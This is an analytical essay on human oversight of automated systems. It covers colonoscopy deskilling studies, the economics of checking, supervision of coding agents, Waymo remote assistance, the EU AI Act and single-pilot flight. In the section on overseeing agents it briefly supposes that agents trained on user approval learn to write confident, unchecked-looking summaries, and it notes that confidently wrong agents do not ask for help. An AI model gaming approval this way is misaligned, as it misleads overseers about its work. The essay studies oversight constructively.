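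Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. The researchers compared 795 examinations from the three months before its introduction with 648 from the three months after, all done without AI by the same 19 experienced doctors. The detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, and the fall remained after adjusting for factors including the patients' age and sex.

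Poland suspended its bowel cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, at almost the same time as the centres introduced AI, and they used the free capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations rose from 795 in the first period to 1,382 in the second, including those with AI. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, or the new patients may have had fewer adenomas. In her commentary *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, Zhou (2025) points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, which could strongly affect detection.

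The examinations with AI give another reason for doubt. Their detection rate was 25.3%, higher than 22.4% but still below the 28.4% that the same centres achieved before they had AI. Budzyń and colleagues think trials may therefore exaggerate the benefit of AI, because they compare it with doctors whom AI has already made worse. But a change in patients or workload that lowered both later figures would fit the numbers at least as well.

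Even if AI caused the fall, "deskilling" may be the wrong word for it. The doctors had an average of 27.6 years of experience, and it would be odd for them to lose much of their skill in three months. They may have just looked less carefully on days without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that doctors used to working with AI become less motivated and less focused, which would need a different remedy from retraining.

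A prospective trial found no such effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The researchers counted the examinations in which doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
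|---|---|---|---|
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Inexperienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

AI helped the inexperienced doctors while they had it. Afterwards, neither group was significantly better or worse than at the start. The results for the experienced doctors don't fit well with a fall as large as the Polish one, though a smaller loss is possible. The results for the inexperienced doctors are weaker evidence, because three of the seven did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

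Both studies could be right. The Polish doctors kept switching between days with and without AI, while the Norwegians knew it was gone. A doctor who will have the AI back tomorrow may still rely on it today in a way that someone who has lost it does not.

AI can also build skill. *Artificial intelligence-based expert trajectory guidance* describes a July 2026 experiment in which trainees learned to stitch kidney wounds with a surgical robot. Some saw the path an expert's instruments would take. At the final test, without the guidance, those trainees still did better than the others on six key measures. They had made every stitch themselves, whereas a polyp detector does part of the searching for the doctor.

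A person's career stage also matters. *Rethinking AI in clinical decision support* distinguishes deskilling, the loss of an ability someone already has, from "never-skilling", in which a beginner doesn't acquire the ability because the AI does the work that would have taught it. A third risk, "mis-skilling", is learning the AI's mistakes. Neither colonoscopy study can rule out never-skilling, because even the least experienced Norwegian doctors had already done at least 100 examinations.

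### Overseeing AI agents

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that overseeing an AI agent weakens the abilities that oversight requires. Someone using an agent has to pursue their own goal, approve the agent's actions and judge whether each step is safe, while the agent produces more text than they can read. So they take shortcuts, such as approving requests without reading them or assuming that the agent will do what its plan describes. Because they no longer do the work themselves, they gradually lose the knowledge they would need to judge it.

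If developers treat users' approval as a sign of success and train agents on it, tired users may teach the agents to write confident summaries that are easy to accept without checking. Later users would then find it even harder to stay alert.

This is a position paper with no experiment, and some steps in its argument are better supported than others. The programming experiment with silent defects supports the claim about shortcuts, since most people who missed a defect had checked only in a general way. Lasting harm is harder to show. Mitchell and colleagues cite developers' accounts of their own decline and a study that found weaker brain connectivity in people writing essays with a language model. But writing an essay with a chatbot differs from supervising an agent, and a brain that works less during an assisted task may work as well as ever on the next one. Mitchell and colleagues present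 the training loop only as a possibility.

The harm may come from no longer doing the work rather than from overseeing it, since a programmer who took a year off would also get rusty. Overseeing can even teach people something if they find out what they missed. Participants in the programming experiment fixed more silent defects after seeing their results on the first three programs. But the experiment covered only a single session, and most people who supervise agents at work don't get such feedback.

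One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise. They add that agents are changing faster than people can adjust. This second point is stronger, because a developer who has learned over several months where one model tends to go wrong may find that its successor makes different mistakes.

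### Remedies by the time available

Training the operator won't help with a failure that develops within seconds. Bainbridge thought nobody should build a plant if such a failure would have unacceptable consequences and engineers cannot provide a reliable automatic response.

When operators have a little more time to respond, they can take a rehearsed action that delays the damage while they think. In the chemical plant, a well-drilled operator might open the spare cooling line within a minute of the alarm, before knowing what is wrong. The temperature is then 87 °C. If the extra cooling slows the rise to half a degree a minute, the remaining 8 °C will take 16 minutes, which is ample time to diagnose the fault. On flight 447, the equivalent would have been to keep the pitch and thrust that had held the aircraft level until the autopilot disconnected.

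Such a drill has to be safe whatever the cause. Extra cooling, for example, is the wrong response to a faulty sensor that reads too high. Bainbridge therefore wanted designers to understand the possible failures well enough to cover every category of failure, and operators to practise often on an accurate simulator. If a drill takes more actions than anyone can carry out in the time available, she would automate some of them.

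For slower failures, the simplest way to keep a skill is to use it. Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, and added that "if this suggestion is laughable then simulator practice must be provided." Some operators choose manual control on their own. She knew of a plant where managers had to be present at night because otherwise the operators switched the process to manual. Lee and Seppelt report that some pilots turn off the autopilot to stay in practice.

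Practice has to cover the skills that fade. Casner and colleagues think that flying by hand while following the flight director probably isn't enough to maintain pilots' instrument-reading skills, and they recommend more frequent practice in navigation and diagnosis, possibly on ordinary computers. Pilots could also follow the automation more actively during normal flights, but they were not sure that people can get much better at that.

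Mitchell and colleagues also propose that people who oversee agents should regularly do the underlying task without AI, switch between assisted and unassisted work, and write down their own judgement before they see the agent's. The Polish doctors were already doing something like the second of these, using AI on some days and not on others. If AI did cause the fall in detection, regular unassisted work was not enough to prevent it, and doctors may also need to see their detection rates for the days without AI.

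How elaborate a simulator must be depends on what it is meant to teach. Bainbridge thought a very primitive one could teach the basic behaviour of a process, and simple pictures of the control panel were enough for faults that operators can recognise from steady readings. Faults that show only in how the readings change need a simulator whose readings change over time. Training fast, accurate reactions takes a close replica of the real system, which she considered a necessary cost where safety depends on them.

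### What nobody can rehearse

Instructors cannot simulate an unknown fault. They may also be unable to accurately simulate a fault that engineers have predicted but never seen, because the simulator may not behave as the real plant would. An operator who learns from an inaccurate simulation may be worse off than one who knows they have no experience of the fault. Learning to recognise a list of faults also helps little when the fault is not on the list or the operator has to choose the remedy.

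Surprise is also hard to reproduce in a simulator. An instructor can pick a rare event that the trainees have never met, which Bainbridge recommended as practice in solving problems from what they know. But trainees in a simulator expect something to fail, whereas the crew of flight 447 had been cruising for hours with the autopilot on.

Time is usually less of a problem with a coding agent, because a developer can often stop the agent and return to the unfinished program later. But the developer lacks an up-to-date understanding of the program, because the agent may have written thousands of lines that no person has read. Developers can't practise on a program before it exists, but they can practise finding faults in unfamiliar code. They can also have the agent work in steps small enough for them to read the code as it goes.

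## What human monitoring costs and when it is worth paying for

Reading an agent's code as the agent writes it takes developer time that the employer could use for other work. Whether a check is worth the time depends on how often the machine is wrong, how many of its errors the person catches, and how much harm an uncaught error does.

### The checking-cost calculation

Let *a* be the machine's cost per task, *m* the cost of checking one result, *p* the probability that a result is wrong, *d* the share of errors that the check catches, and *L* the loss from each error that gets through. Without a check, a task costs *a* + *pL* on average. With a check, it costs *a* + *m* + *p*(1 − *d*)*L*. Checking therefore saves money when *m* < *pdL*, that is, when a check costs less than the loss it prevents on average.

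The so-so machine from the discussion of the cost condition costs $2.50 a task, and the worker it would replace costs $3.00. Suppose a check costs $1 and catches 70% of the machine's errors, and the worker gets 1% of tasks wrong.

| Machine's error rate | Loss per uncaught error | Machine, unchecked | Machine, checked | Worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $100 | $4.50 | $4.10 | $4.00 |
| 0.5% | $100 | $3.00 | $3.65 | $4.00 |
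| 0.5% | $10,000 | $52.50 | $18.50 | $103.00 |

At an error rate of 2%, the check costs $1 and prevents $1.40 of losses, so it is worth paying for. But the worker is cheaper than the machine with the check, so the firm would do better not to automate. If engineers bring the error rate down to 0.5%, the same check prevents only 35 cents of losses, and the firm should leave the machine unchecked. If each uncaught error costs $10,000 at that lower rate, the check prevents $35 of losses and is worth paying for again.

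When an error costs $100, the checked machine is the cheapest of the three options only while its error rate is between about 1.4% and 1.7%. Above that range it is cheaper to keep the worker, and below it the machine is cheaper without the check. When an error costs $10,000, the range is about 0.014% to 3.3%. Routine human checking is therefore worthwhile mainly where errors are expensive. Where they are cheap, checking may be worthwhile only for a short period, after the machine becomes good enough to use and before it becomes good enough to run unchecked.

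### What the calculation assumes

The least realistic assumption is that *d* is constant. People's detection rates vary with how rare and how visible the errors are, and with what else the person has to do. The programmers who supervised a coding agent fixed 39% of its silent defects. At that rate, the checked machine in the first row would cost $4.72 a task, more than the unchecked one.

A check is worth paying for if the reviewer's detection rate is at least *m*/(*pL*), where *m* is the cost of the check, *p* is the machine's error rate and *L* is the loss from an error that gets through. If a check costs $1, the minimum detection rate is 50% for a 2% error rate and a $100 loss. It falls to 2% for a 0.5% error rate and a $10,000 loss, so even a poor check is worth having when errors are expensive enough. A firm that measured its reviewers' detection rate when the machine failed often may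 overvalue their work once failures become rare.

The cost of a check, *m*, must also include training, simulator practice, the delay before a customer gets the result, and false alarms, as well as the reviewer's reading time. If the reviewer wrongly flags 5% of correct results, the 40-cent advantage of checking at a 2% error rate disappears once investigating each false flag costs more than about $8.

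A firm may bear only part of the loss from an error. Suppose 2% of cases contain an error, and each uncaught error does $100 of harm, $70 of it to customers and bystanders. A $1 check that catches 70% of errors would save everyone together an average of $1.40 per case, but it would save the firm only 42 cents. The firm will not pay for the check unless a regulator, a court or its customers make it bear more of the harm.

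Finally, the calculation assumes that each error is a separate event and that a checker is always free. Neither assumption holds when one person monitors many machines and they all have problems at once.

### How many machines one person can supervise

In robotics, "fan-out" is the number of robots that one person can operate effectively. Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it as (*NT* + *IE*)/*IE*. Neglect tolerance (*NT*) is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort (*IE*) is roughly how long the person then needs to get it going again. If a robot works for nine minutes and then needs one minute of attention, one person can keep ten robots busy.

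The formula suggests that one person can supervise more robots if the robots work alone for longer or each intervention is quicker. But these two goals can conflict. Olsen and Goodrich imagine a robot that can act alone for a long time if someone describes the world and the desired behaviour to it in formal logic. Writing that description could take so much effort that the person has less free time than before. Slowing a robot down also raises its neglect tolerance, because it takes longer to reach the next obstacle, but this usually benefits nobody.

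Coding agents have a similar problem. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), the median Claude Code turn (the time it works before stopping) lasted about 45 seconds. If a developer takes 45 seconds to read the result and reply, the fan-out is two. The longest turns, about one in 1,000, lasted over 45 minutes. If a developer needs 15 minutes to understand the result of a 45-minute turn, the fan-out is four. The developer can then supervise only twice as many agents, even though each works 60 times as long.

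Real fan-out tends to be lower than the formula predicts. People have to remember what each robot was doing, so interaction effort rises as they take on more robots. The robots may also get in each other's way, or there may not be enough work for them all. *Fan-Out Revisited* (2025) adds that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can manage alone with how long its supervisor thinks it can. A supervisor who returns after five minutes to a robot that could have worked for nine can run six robots instead of ten. In an experiment, the two most common models overestimated fan-out, as the researchers had predicted.

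### Remote assistance for driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are a large commercial test of how few people can support an automated system. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), the company had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for about 43 cars. Agents answer questions that a car sends when its software is uncertain, and the software can override their advice. The agents do not drive the cars or watch them continuously.

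For a long time, China required about one remote operator for every three vehicles, but it has since loosened the rule, according to Human Progress. If each remote worker costs $30 an hour, the old Chinese ratio adds $10 to the hourly cost of each car, and Waymo's ratio adds about 70 cents.

Nobody outside the companies knows how often the cars need help. For the report *Remote Back Seat Operators*, US Senator Edward J. Markey's staff asked seven companies, and all of them refused to answer. Waymo's figures do allow an upper limit on the average time agents spend helping per ride. Seventy agents on duty around the clock work about 11,800 hours a week, and the cars provided over 400,000 rides a week. Even if the agents were always busy, they would average less than 1.8 minutes per ride, which costs under 90 cents at $30 an hour.

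The fleet has since grown to about 4,000 cars, and *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) reports a plan to increase it fivefold. At the February ratio, 20,000 cars would need about 470 agents on duty. If each car needed help half as often, about 235 agents could do the work on an ordinary day.

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a substation fire cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and put traffic lights out. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked a human agent to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, and that a spike in these requests created a backlog that delayed the answers.

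More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. People had to retrieve cars by hand at least 63 times. Stalled cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the blackout.

The fan-out formula shows how quickly this can happen. Suppose one agent looks after 40 cars, and each drives for an hour before it needs a one-minute answer. The fan-out is 61, so the agent has time to spare. In a blackout, each car might drive for only 15 minutes before it needs an answer. The fan-out falls to 16, and the agent needs 40 minutes to answer all 40 cars. Each car drives for 15 of those minutes and stands still for 25, so at any moment about 25 of the 40 cars are blocking the road.

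Stanford CIS, a law school centre, pointed out that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking others, so somebody had to free them in the right order. An agent who sees each car as a separate case may not know which to move first.

Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not seem to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure". Bad weather can cause a similar surge. KrASIA's *China’s robotaxis are creating a new kind of desk job* describes a remote assistant at the Chinese company Pony.ai who spent several hours of a hailstorm checking stopped cars and calling their passengers.

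A company can prepare for such days by paying for agents who usually have little to do, or by having the cars send fewer confirmation requests. Waymo introduced the requests as a precaution when its service was small, and it chose to reduce them by giving its cars information about power cuts, so that they can cross junctions more decisively when the traffic lights are out. Dropping some requests is sensible if the agents nearly always approved the car's plan, but it also removes a check, and that could make the cars less safe if the agents often corrected them.

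Much of the harm in the blackout fell on people who were not Waymo's customers. California has since decided to make companies bear more of it through fines. Moon (2026) reports in *California will fine robotaxi companies if their vehicles block first responders* that the fines apply when a car blocks responders for more than 30 minutes. The fines raise *L* for the company and give it a reason to keep more agents on duty.

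Help on request also depends on the car detecting that it needs help. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered an active construction closure (Nusca, 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*). If those cars did not request help, having more agents available to answer would not have stopped them.

### Whether checking becomes the scarce input

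So far, each check has cost a fixed $1. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that people's capacity to check will become the main limit on the economy as AI makes tasks cheap to carry out. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) loosely means AI that can do most of the mental work people do.

In their model, the cost of automating a task falls as computing power and recorded knowledge grow. The cost of checking the result is *w* × *t*/*S*, where *w* is the checker's wage, *t* is how long it takes to find out whether the result is good, and *S* is the checker's experience. A programming error may show up in milliseconds, while an investment in a new company may take years to prove good or bad. Experts can predict some outcomes before they appear, but they also earn more. An expert who works twice as fast as another checker but earns three times as much costs 50%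 more per check.

Catalini and colleagues then compare the share of tasks that machines can do affordably with the share that people can afford to check. They expect the gap to widen because computing power keeps growing while human time does not. Two other processes widen it further. When AI takes over junior work, fewer people gain the experience they need to become checkers. And when experts record what they know or correct AI's work, they produce data that can help train AI to replace them.

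The checking-cost calculation supports part of this. The machine's own cost, *a*, does not appear in the condition *m* < *pdL*, so a cheaper machine does not change whether any one result is worth checking. But checking does become a larger share of the total cost. If the machine's cost falls from $2.50 to 10 cents, the checked cost at a 2% error rate and a $100 loss falls from $4.10 to $1.70, and the check's share of that cost rises from 24% to 59%. At the lower price, the firm will probably order far more work. If it orders ten times as many results with the same number of reviewers, their time becomes scarce and *m* rises. Something like this has happened at Anthropic, where human attention had become the limit on what the company's agents could produce.

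One objection is that machines can do much of the checking, as a program did for Claude's billion lines of proofs. Catalini and colleagues allow for this by counting any check a machine can perform, such as a software test, as part of carrying out the task, and only the remaining checks as human checking. It is therefore partly true by definition that machines cannot relieve the shortage. But how much checking remains for people is a question of fact, and the amount could shrink quickly as more checks become automatic.

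Work that nobody can afford to check can still be valuable, although the model also assumes that it produces nothing of value, uses up resources and creates hidden risks. When an error cost $100, the unchecked machine with a 0.5% error rate was the cheapest way to do the task, and people gladly use a free machine translation of a letter without having a translator check it. A wide gap between what machines can do and what people can check is dangerous only where the expected loss, *pL*, is large.

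Another problem with multiplying the wage by the delay is that a checker does not work throughout the years it takes an investment to succeed or fail. Catalini and colleagues justify the formula by saying that the checker is responsible for the outcome the whole time. But insurance can spread that responsibility over many people, and Catalini and colleagues expect companies to sell such insurance.

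Other economists, led by Ajay Agrawal, expect a different human contribution to be scarce, namely flexible judgement about what to do. They see AI as a tool that people operate, and think this judgement will become more valuable as the tools improve. Catalini and colleagues reply that AI will learn this judgement too, once someone has recorded enough of its results, and that people will still have to check whether the work can be trusted. People should therefore learn to choose goals and weigh options if Agrawal's group is right, but to find faults if Catalini's is.

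The most convincing part of the paper is its warning that firms may find it profitable to use AI without enough checking, because other people will bear some of the losses. A firm that pays only $30 of each $100 loss already has this incentive, whether or not human checking becomes the limit on the whole economy.

### Four ways to supervise

An employer can have people approve each action before the machine takes it, step in only when something looks wrong, or audit a sample of finished work. The employer can also have an automated monitor check everything and send suspicious cases to a person.

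Approving each action is the only one of these methods that gives a person the chance to stop every mistake before it happens, but it is slow. If an agent takes 50 actions in an assignment and each approval takes five seconds, the developer is interrupted 50 times and spends over four minutes on approvals. Each request shows only one step, so the developer can still approve a bad plan if every step looks reasonable by itself.

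The newsletter Resilient Cyber cites a 93% approval rate for agents' permission requests. This alone does not show that people approve without reading, because careful users would approve even more if 99% of the requests were harmless. Finding out whether people read the requests would require knowing how many harmful ones they approved.

Asking for approval makes most sense when nobody can undo the action. Anthropic examined almost a million actions by agents that other companies had built on its models, and 0.8% appeared irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer. An agent that asked only about those would interrupt its user about eight times in 1,000 actions. But an irreversible action mislabelled as reversible would go ahead without approval.

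Monitoring takes less labor when people step in only if they see a problem, because one person can watch several machines. This works if problems become visible early enough to correct. A developer may see that an agent is editing the wrong file and stop it, but is unlikely to notice a wrong formula in a file that scrolls past.

The main value of auditing a sample is information about the machine's error rate, *p*. The audit prevents few losses directly. If checking a result saves more than it costs, the firm would gain more by checking every similar result, and if it doesn't, checking even a tenth of them loses money. Suppose a firm handles 100,000 tasks a month, an uncaught error costs $100, and the firm does not know whether the error rate is 2% or 0.5%. If it checks 1,000 results for $1,000, it can expect to find about 14 errors if the rate is 2% and three or four if it is 0.5%. Compared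 with the better choice, checking nothing at the higher rate would cost the firm $40,000 a month, and checking everything at the lower rate would cost it $65,000, so the audit is well worth its price.

An automated monitor costs little enough to run on every task. The table compares the approaches for 1,000 tasks and a loss of $100 per uncaught error. As before, a human check costs $1 and catches 70% of errors. The other figures are made up for illustration. Watching for exceptions costs 25 cents a task and catches 40% of errors, and the audit covers 10% of results. The monitor costs 5 cents a task and flags 80% of errors and 5% of correct results. A person then checks every flagged result.

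| Form of supervision | Cost of supervising (2% errors) | Errors that get through | Supervision plus losses | The same total at 0.5% errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 20 | $2,000 | $500 |
| Person checks every result | $1,000 | 6 | $1,600 | $1,150 |
| Person steps in by exception | $250 | 12 | $1,450 | $550 |
| Person audits 10% of results | $100 | 18.6 | $1,960 | $565 |
| Monitor flags cases for a person | $115 | 8.8 | $995 | $324 |

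The monitor lets more errors through than a full human check but costs about a ninth as much. With these figures, it is also the only form of supervision that saves more than it costs when the error rate is 0.5%. An employer can also combine the monitor with a small audit of the cases it passed, which would show what it misses.

The advantage depends on the monitor catching the first machine's errors. Catalini and colleagues warn that AI systems checking one another may share the same blind spots and give people false confidence. If the monitor flagged only 30% of errors, the total cost at a 2% error rate would rise to $1,685, more than the cost of having a person check everything. The person would never see most of the errors, and the short list of flagged cases would make the machine look more reliable than it was.

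### How supervision of Claude Code changes with experience

Anthropic published evidence in February 2026 on how people choose among these approaches. Claude Code requires the user's approval unless the user turns this off. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in roughly 20% of their sessions. People who had reached 750 sessions used it in over 40%.

More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for those with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as people switching from approving each step to watching for trouble. That is plausible, because someone who has to approve every step can stop the agent by refusing, and has less need to interrupt.

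These figures do not measure the share of errors people catch, which would require knowing how many errors the agent made and how many of them a user corrected. Suppose 10 of a new user's 100 turns contain an error, and the user interrupts 5 of those 10. An experienced user gives the agent harder work, so 30 of 100 turns contain an error, and the user interrupts 9 of those 30. The experienced user interrupts more often (9% of turns rather than 5%) but catches a smaller share of the errors (30% rather than 50%).

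Many interruptions are unrelated to errors. In a sample of 500,000, people gave missing technical context or corrections in 32% of cases. In 17% the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7% the user already had enough help to continue alone. People also catch errors after the agent has finished, by reading or testing the program, and those do not count as interruptions.

The people with 750 sessions may differ from beginners in more than experience. Those who disliked the agent, or whose work did not suit it, had probably stopped using it before reaching that number. So the figures do not measure how much any one person's habits change.

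Data from Anthropic's staff come a little closer to measuring results. Between August and December 2025, the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, while the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. This suggests less intervention did not seriously harm the results. But Claude itself judged whether each task had succeeded, and it could have missed the same errors as the users.

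The agent also stopped on its own to ask questions more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones, and on the most complex tasks it did so more often than people interrupted it. This resembles Waymo's remote assistance and has the same weakness, since an agent that is confidently wrong will not ask.

Anthropic concludes that regulators should not require people to approve every action an agent takes, because this would create friction without necessarily making agents safer. The company sells the agent, so it gains if people can use it with less friction. Its argument is reasonable for most programming, where people can test the result before releasing it. The researchers note that checking an agent's work may take much more effort in law, medicine or finance. In those fields, a person's approval may also be legally required, even when checking isn't worth the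 effort.

### When a human check makes results worse

People who can overrule a machine sometimes do so when it is right, and the calculation so far has left out this harm. If a reviewer replaces a share *h* of correct results with wrong ones, checking is worthwhile only when *m* + (1 − *p*)*hL* < *pdL*.

For the machine with a 0.5% error rate and a $10,000 loss per error, the $1 check prevents $35 of losses per task. But if the reviewer spoils one correct result in 200, that adds $49.75 of new losses per task, and the firm would be better off without the check even if it were free. The check is worth its $1 only if the reviewer spoils fewer than about one correct result in 290. Higher stakes do not help here, because they raise the losses from the reviewer's mistakes in the same proportion as the losses from the machine's.

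Remote assistance has made a car's behavior worse in at least one case. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey cites a federal investigation that found a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus that had its stop sign out, after relying on incorrect information from a remote agent. The companies had assured the senator that their cars would ignore dangerous advice.

Experiments suggest that this is a common problem. *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured how well people, an AI system and the two together performed the same task. On average, people with AI did better than people alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone by 0.23. A difference of 0.2 is usually called small and 0.5 medium.

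The result depended on whether people or the AI performed better alone. Where people were better, the combination beat both, by 0.46. Where the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54. One set of experiments the researchers cite used the same design for different tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%.

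In over 95% of the systems Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's answer. They suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. If so, human checks fail on tasks that the machine does better than the person, which is where people would be most tempted to add a check for reassurance. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer did not help on average.

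The AI systems in these experiments are old, so the averages are a poor guide to current systems. The pattern may matter more now, because AI has since become better than people at many more tasks. But some of the losses may come from the experiments' design. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 papers behind the review. In the typical experiment, participants worked through about 30 cases in a single session, with no practice and no feedback on whether their answers were right, so they had little chance to learn when the AI was reliable.

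Only ten of the papers included conditions that gave people such feedback. In those conditions, the combination tended to do slightly better than the better of the two alone, by 0.12, compared with a loss of 0.17 without feedback. The difference between these results was uncertain. It was larger where people also saw explanations: a gain of 0.30 with feedback and a loss of 0.31 without it. None of the experiments directly compared feedback with no feedback, so something else about those studies may explain the difference. Berger and colleagues ask for experiments that make this comparison.

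Recent medical evidence is hard to fit into this comparison. In the Norwegian colonoscopy trial, for example, the AI only marked growths for a doctor to judge. Because there was no result for the AI alone, the trial can show whether AI improves doctors' work but not whether doctors make the AI's work worse.

Colonoscopy also shows why feedback may be hard to provide outside an experiment. When a doctor removes a growth, a laboratory can examine it and report whether it was an adenoma. But if the doctor ignores a mark on the screen, there is no tissue to examine, and the doctor may not learn for years, if ever, whether the AI was right.

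Giving the person and the machine separate parts of a task might avoid some of the losses. For instance, a person could supply facts that the machine lacks without redoing its calculation. Only three experiments in the review divided the work in advance. Their average gain was 0.22, but with so few results it could easily be due to chance.

A reviewer who lowers accuracy may still be worth keeping, because some errors cost far more than others, and most of these experiments count them all equally. A reviewer who makes ten correct answers wrong, at a cost of $10 each, but stops one error that would have cost $10,000 makes the system less accurate and saves $9,900.

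## Responsibility and law as reasons to keep a person in charge

A company may also need a person in charge to answer for harm, hold the authority to stop the system, hear appeals and settle conflicts between values. These duties have little to do with catching errors, and the person who holds them need not be good at monitoring the system or be the one who monitors it.

Suppose a bank's program wrongly refuses loans to a thousand people. They will want someone to explain what happened, put it right and pay for the damage. The program owns nothing, so it cannot pay, and punishing it would deter nobody. The bank can pay, but if a fine costs less than fixing the program, it may prefer the fine. That is a reason for the law to hold a named manager responsible as well. The manager does not need to have reviewed any applications, but does need the power to decide how the bank uses the program.

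Hearing appeals is easier than monitoring because the people affected do most of the work of finding errors. Suppose a benefits agency's program refuses 10,000 claims, 5% of them wrongly. If 40% of the people wrongly refused appeal, and 5% of those rightly refused do, officials hear 675 appeals, of which 200, or about 30%, are justified. If officials checked refusals at random, they would find errors in only 5% of them. But the other 300 people wrongly refused never appeal, and those who do go without the money while they wait. Appeals therefore work poorly for harm that can't be undone or that the victim doesn't know about.

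Managers can settle many conflicts between values before a system starts running. The authority to stop the system depends more on monitoring, because someone has to know when to use it. But the warning can come from people outside the company. If a driverless taxi blocks a fire engine, the firefighters will notice, and they need to be able to reach someone at the company who can get the car moved.

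Bainbridge gives another reason to keep a person in charge, which is that the public will not accept high-risk systems with no human component. She offered no evidence for this, and passengers now pay to ride in cars with no driver. But those cars have remote staff, and regulators can fine the company that runs them. Perhaps the public cares less about having a person on board than about having someone to hold responsible. Driverless taxis are weak evidence about aircraft or nuclear plants, though, because a car in trouble can often stop.

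### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of some AI systems. Most of its duties apply to "high-risk" systems, which include safety components of certain regulated products and systems used in eight listed areas, such as justice and education. The Act distinguishes the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, which uses it.

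The European Commission's *Article 14*, as it stood in July 2026, requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The table lists what overseers must be able to do, with examples for a program that ranks job applicants.

| Overseers must be able to | Example |
|---|---|
| Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for anomalies | Notice that it has started to rank all part-time workers low |
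| Stay aware of automation bias | Remember that a high rank can make a weak applicant look strong |
| Interpret its output correctly | Know whether a score of 80 is a percentile or a probability |
| Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Interview someone it ranked last |
| Intervene, or stop it in a safe state | Halt it before the rejections go out |

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. The AI Act requires providers to enable overseers to "remain aware" of this tendency, but not to make sure that they resist it. The programmers who supervised a coding agent left most of its silent defects in place even though they had been warned about the limits of the automatic checks. Laux and Ruschemeier, in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, examine the legal consequences of naming this bias in the Act, including an uneven division of responsibility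 between providers and deployers.

The article sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before the deployer acts on it. If each of them wrongly confirms 20% of false matches, and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly confirm only 4%. But their mistakes may not be independent, since both may be looking at the same blurred photograph. The requirement does not apply in policing, migration, border control and asylum if it is disproportionate under EU or national law, although a false match in those areas can deprive someone of their freedom.

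None of these duties applies yet. The EU has postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for those in regulated products. Gardhouse and colleagues report that a key reason was the delay in writing the technical standards meant to turn the Act's general wording into concrete requirements.

### One pilot at the controls

Under aviation regulations, anyone who wants to remove a pilot from the cockpit must show that flying will be as safe without that pilot. European rules require two pilots on commercial flights in any aircraft with more than nine passenger seats and in all turbojets. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone for two hours or more during the cruise while the other sleeps.

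EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency, had researchers study flights with only one pilot at the controls. The agency concluded that, with current cockpits, they could not sufficiently demonstrate that this would be as safe as having two. *Final report on risk assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs* (Rutten, Zon and Roelen, 2025) gives the reasons.

A pilot may fall ill or pass out. In an older simulation, a colleague took 90 seconds on average to notice subtle signs. A colleague can see that someone is sweating or making odd inputs and can ask what is wrong, but Rutten et al. found no equipment that detects the full range of problems as well. A system that monitors for odd inputs works poorly during cruise, when a healthy pilot may make no inputs for long periods.

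A pilot flying alone also has nobody to check their decisions. In one simulator exercise, a pilot chose the wrong airport for a diversion, and the mistake was found only when the other pilot returned and they reviewed the decision together. The lone pilot may get drowsy too. In another experiment, 80% of crews reported high fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.

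Waking the second pilot does not immediately restore a full crew, because grogginess after sleep can last up to 35 minutes. If the cabin suddenly loses pressure at 35,000 feet, people can act usefully for only 15 to 30 seconds without oxygen, so the sleeper would have to wake, understand the problem and put on a mask in that time. The pilot flying alone may also need a toilet break, since healthy pilots go a little more than two hours between them on average, about as long as the planned solo period.

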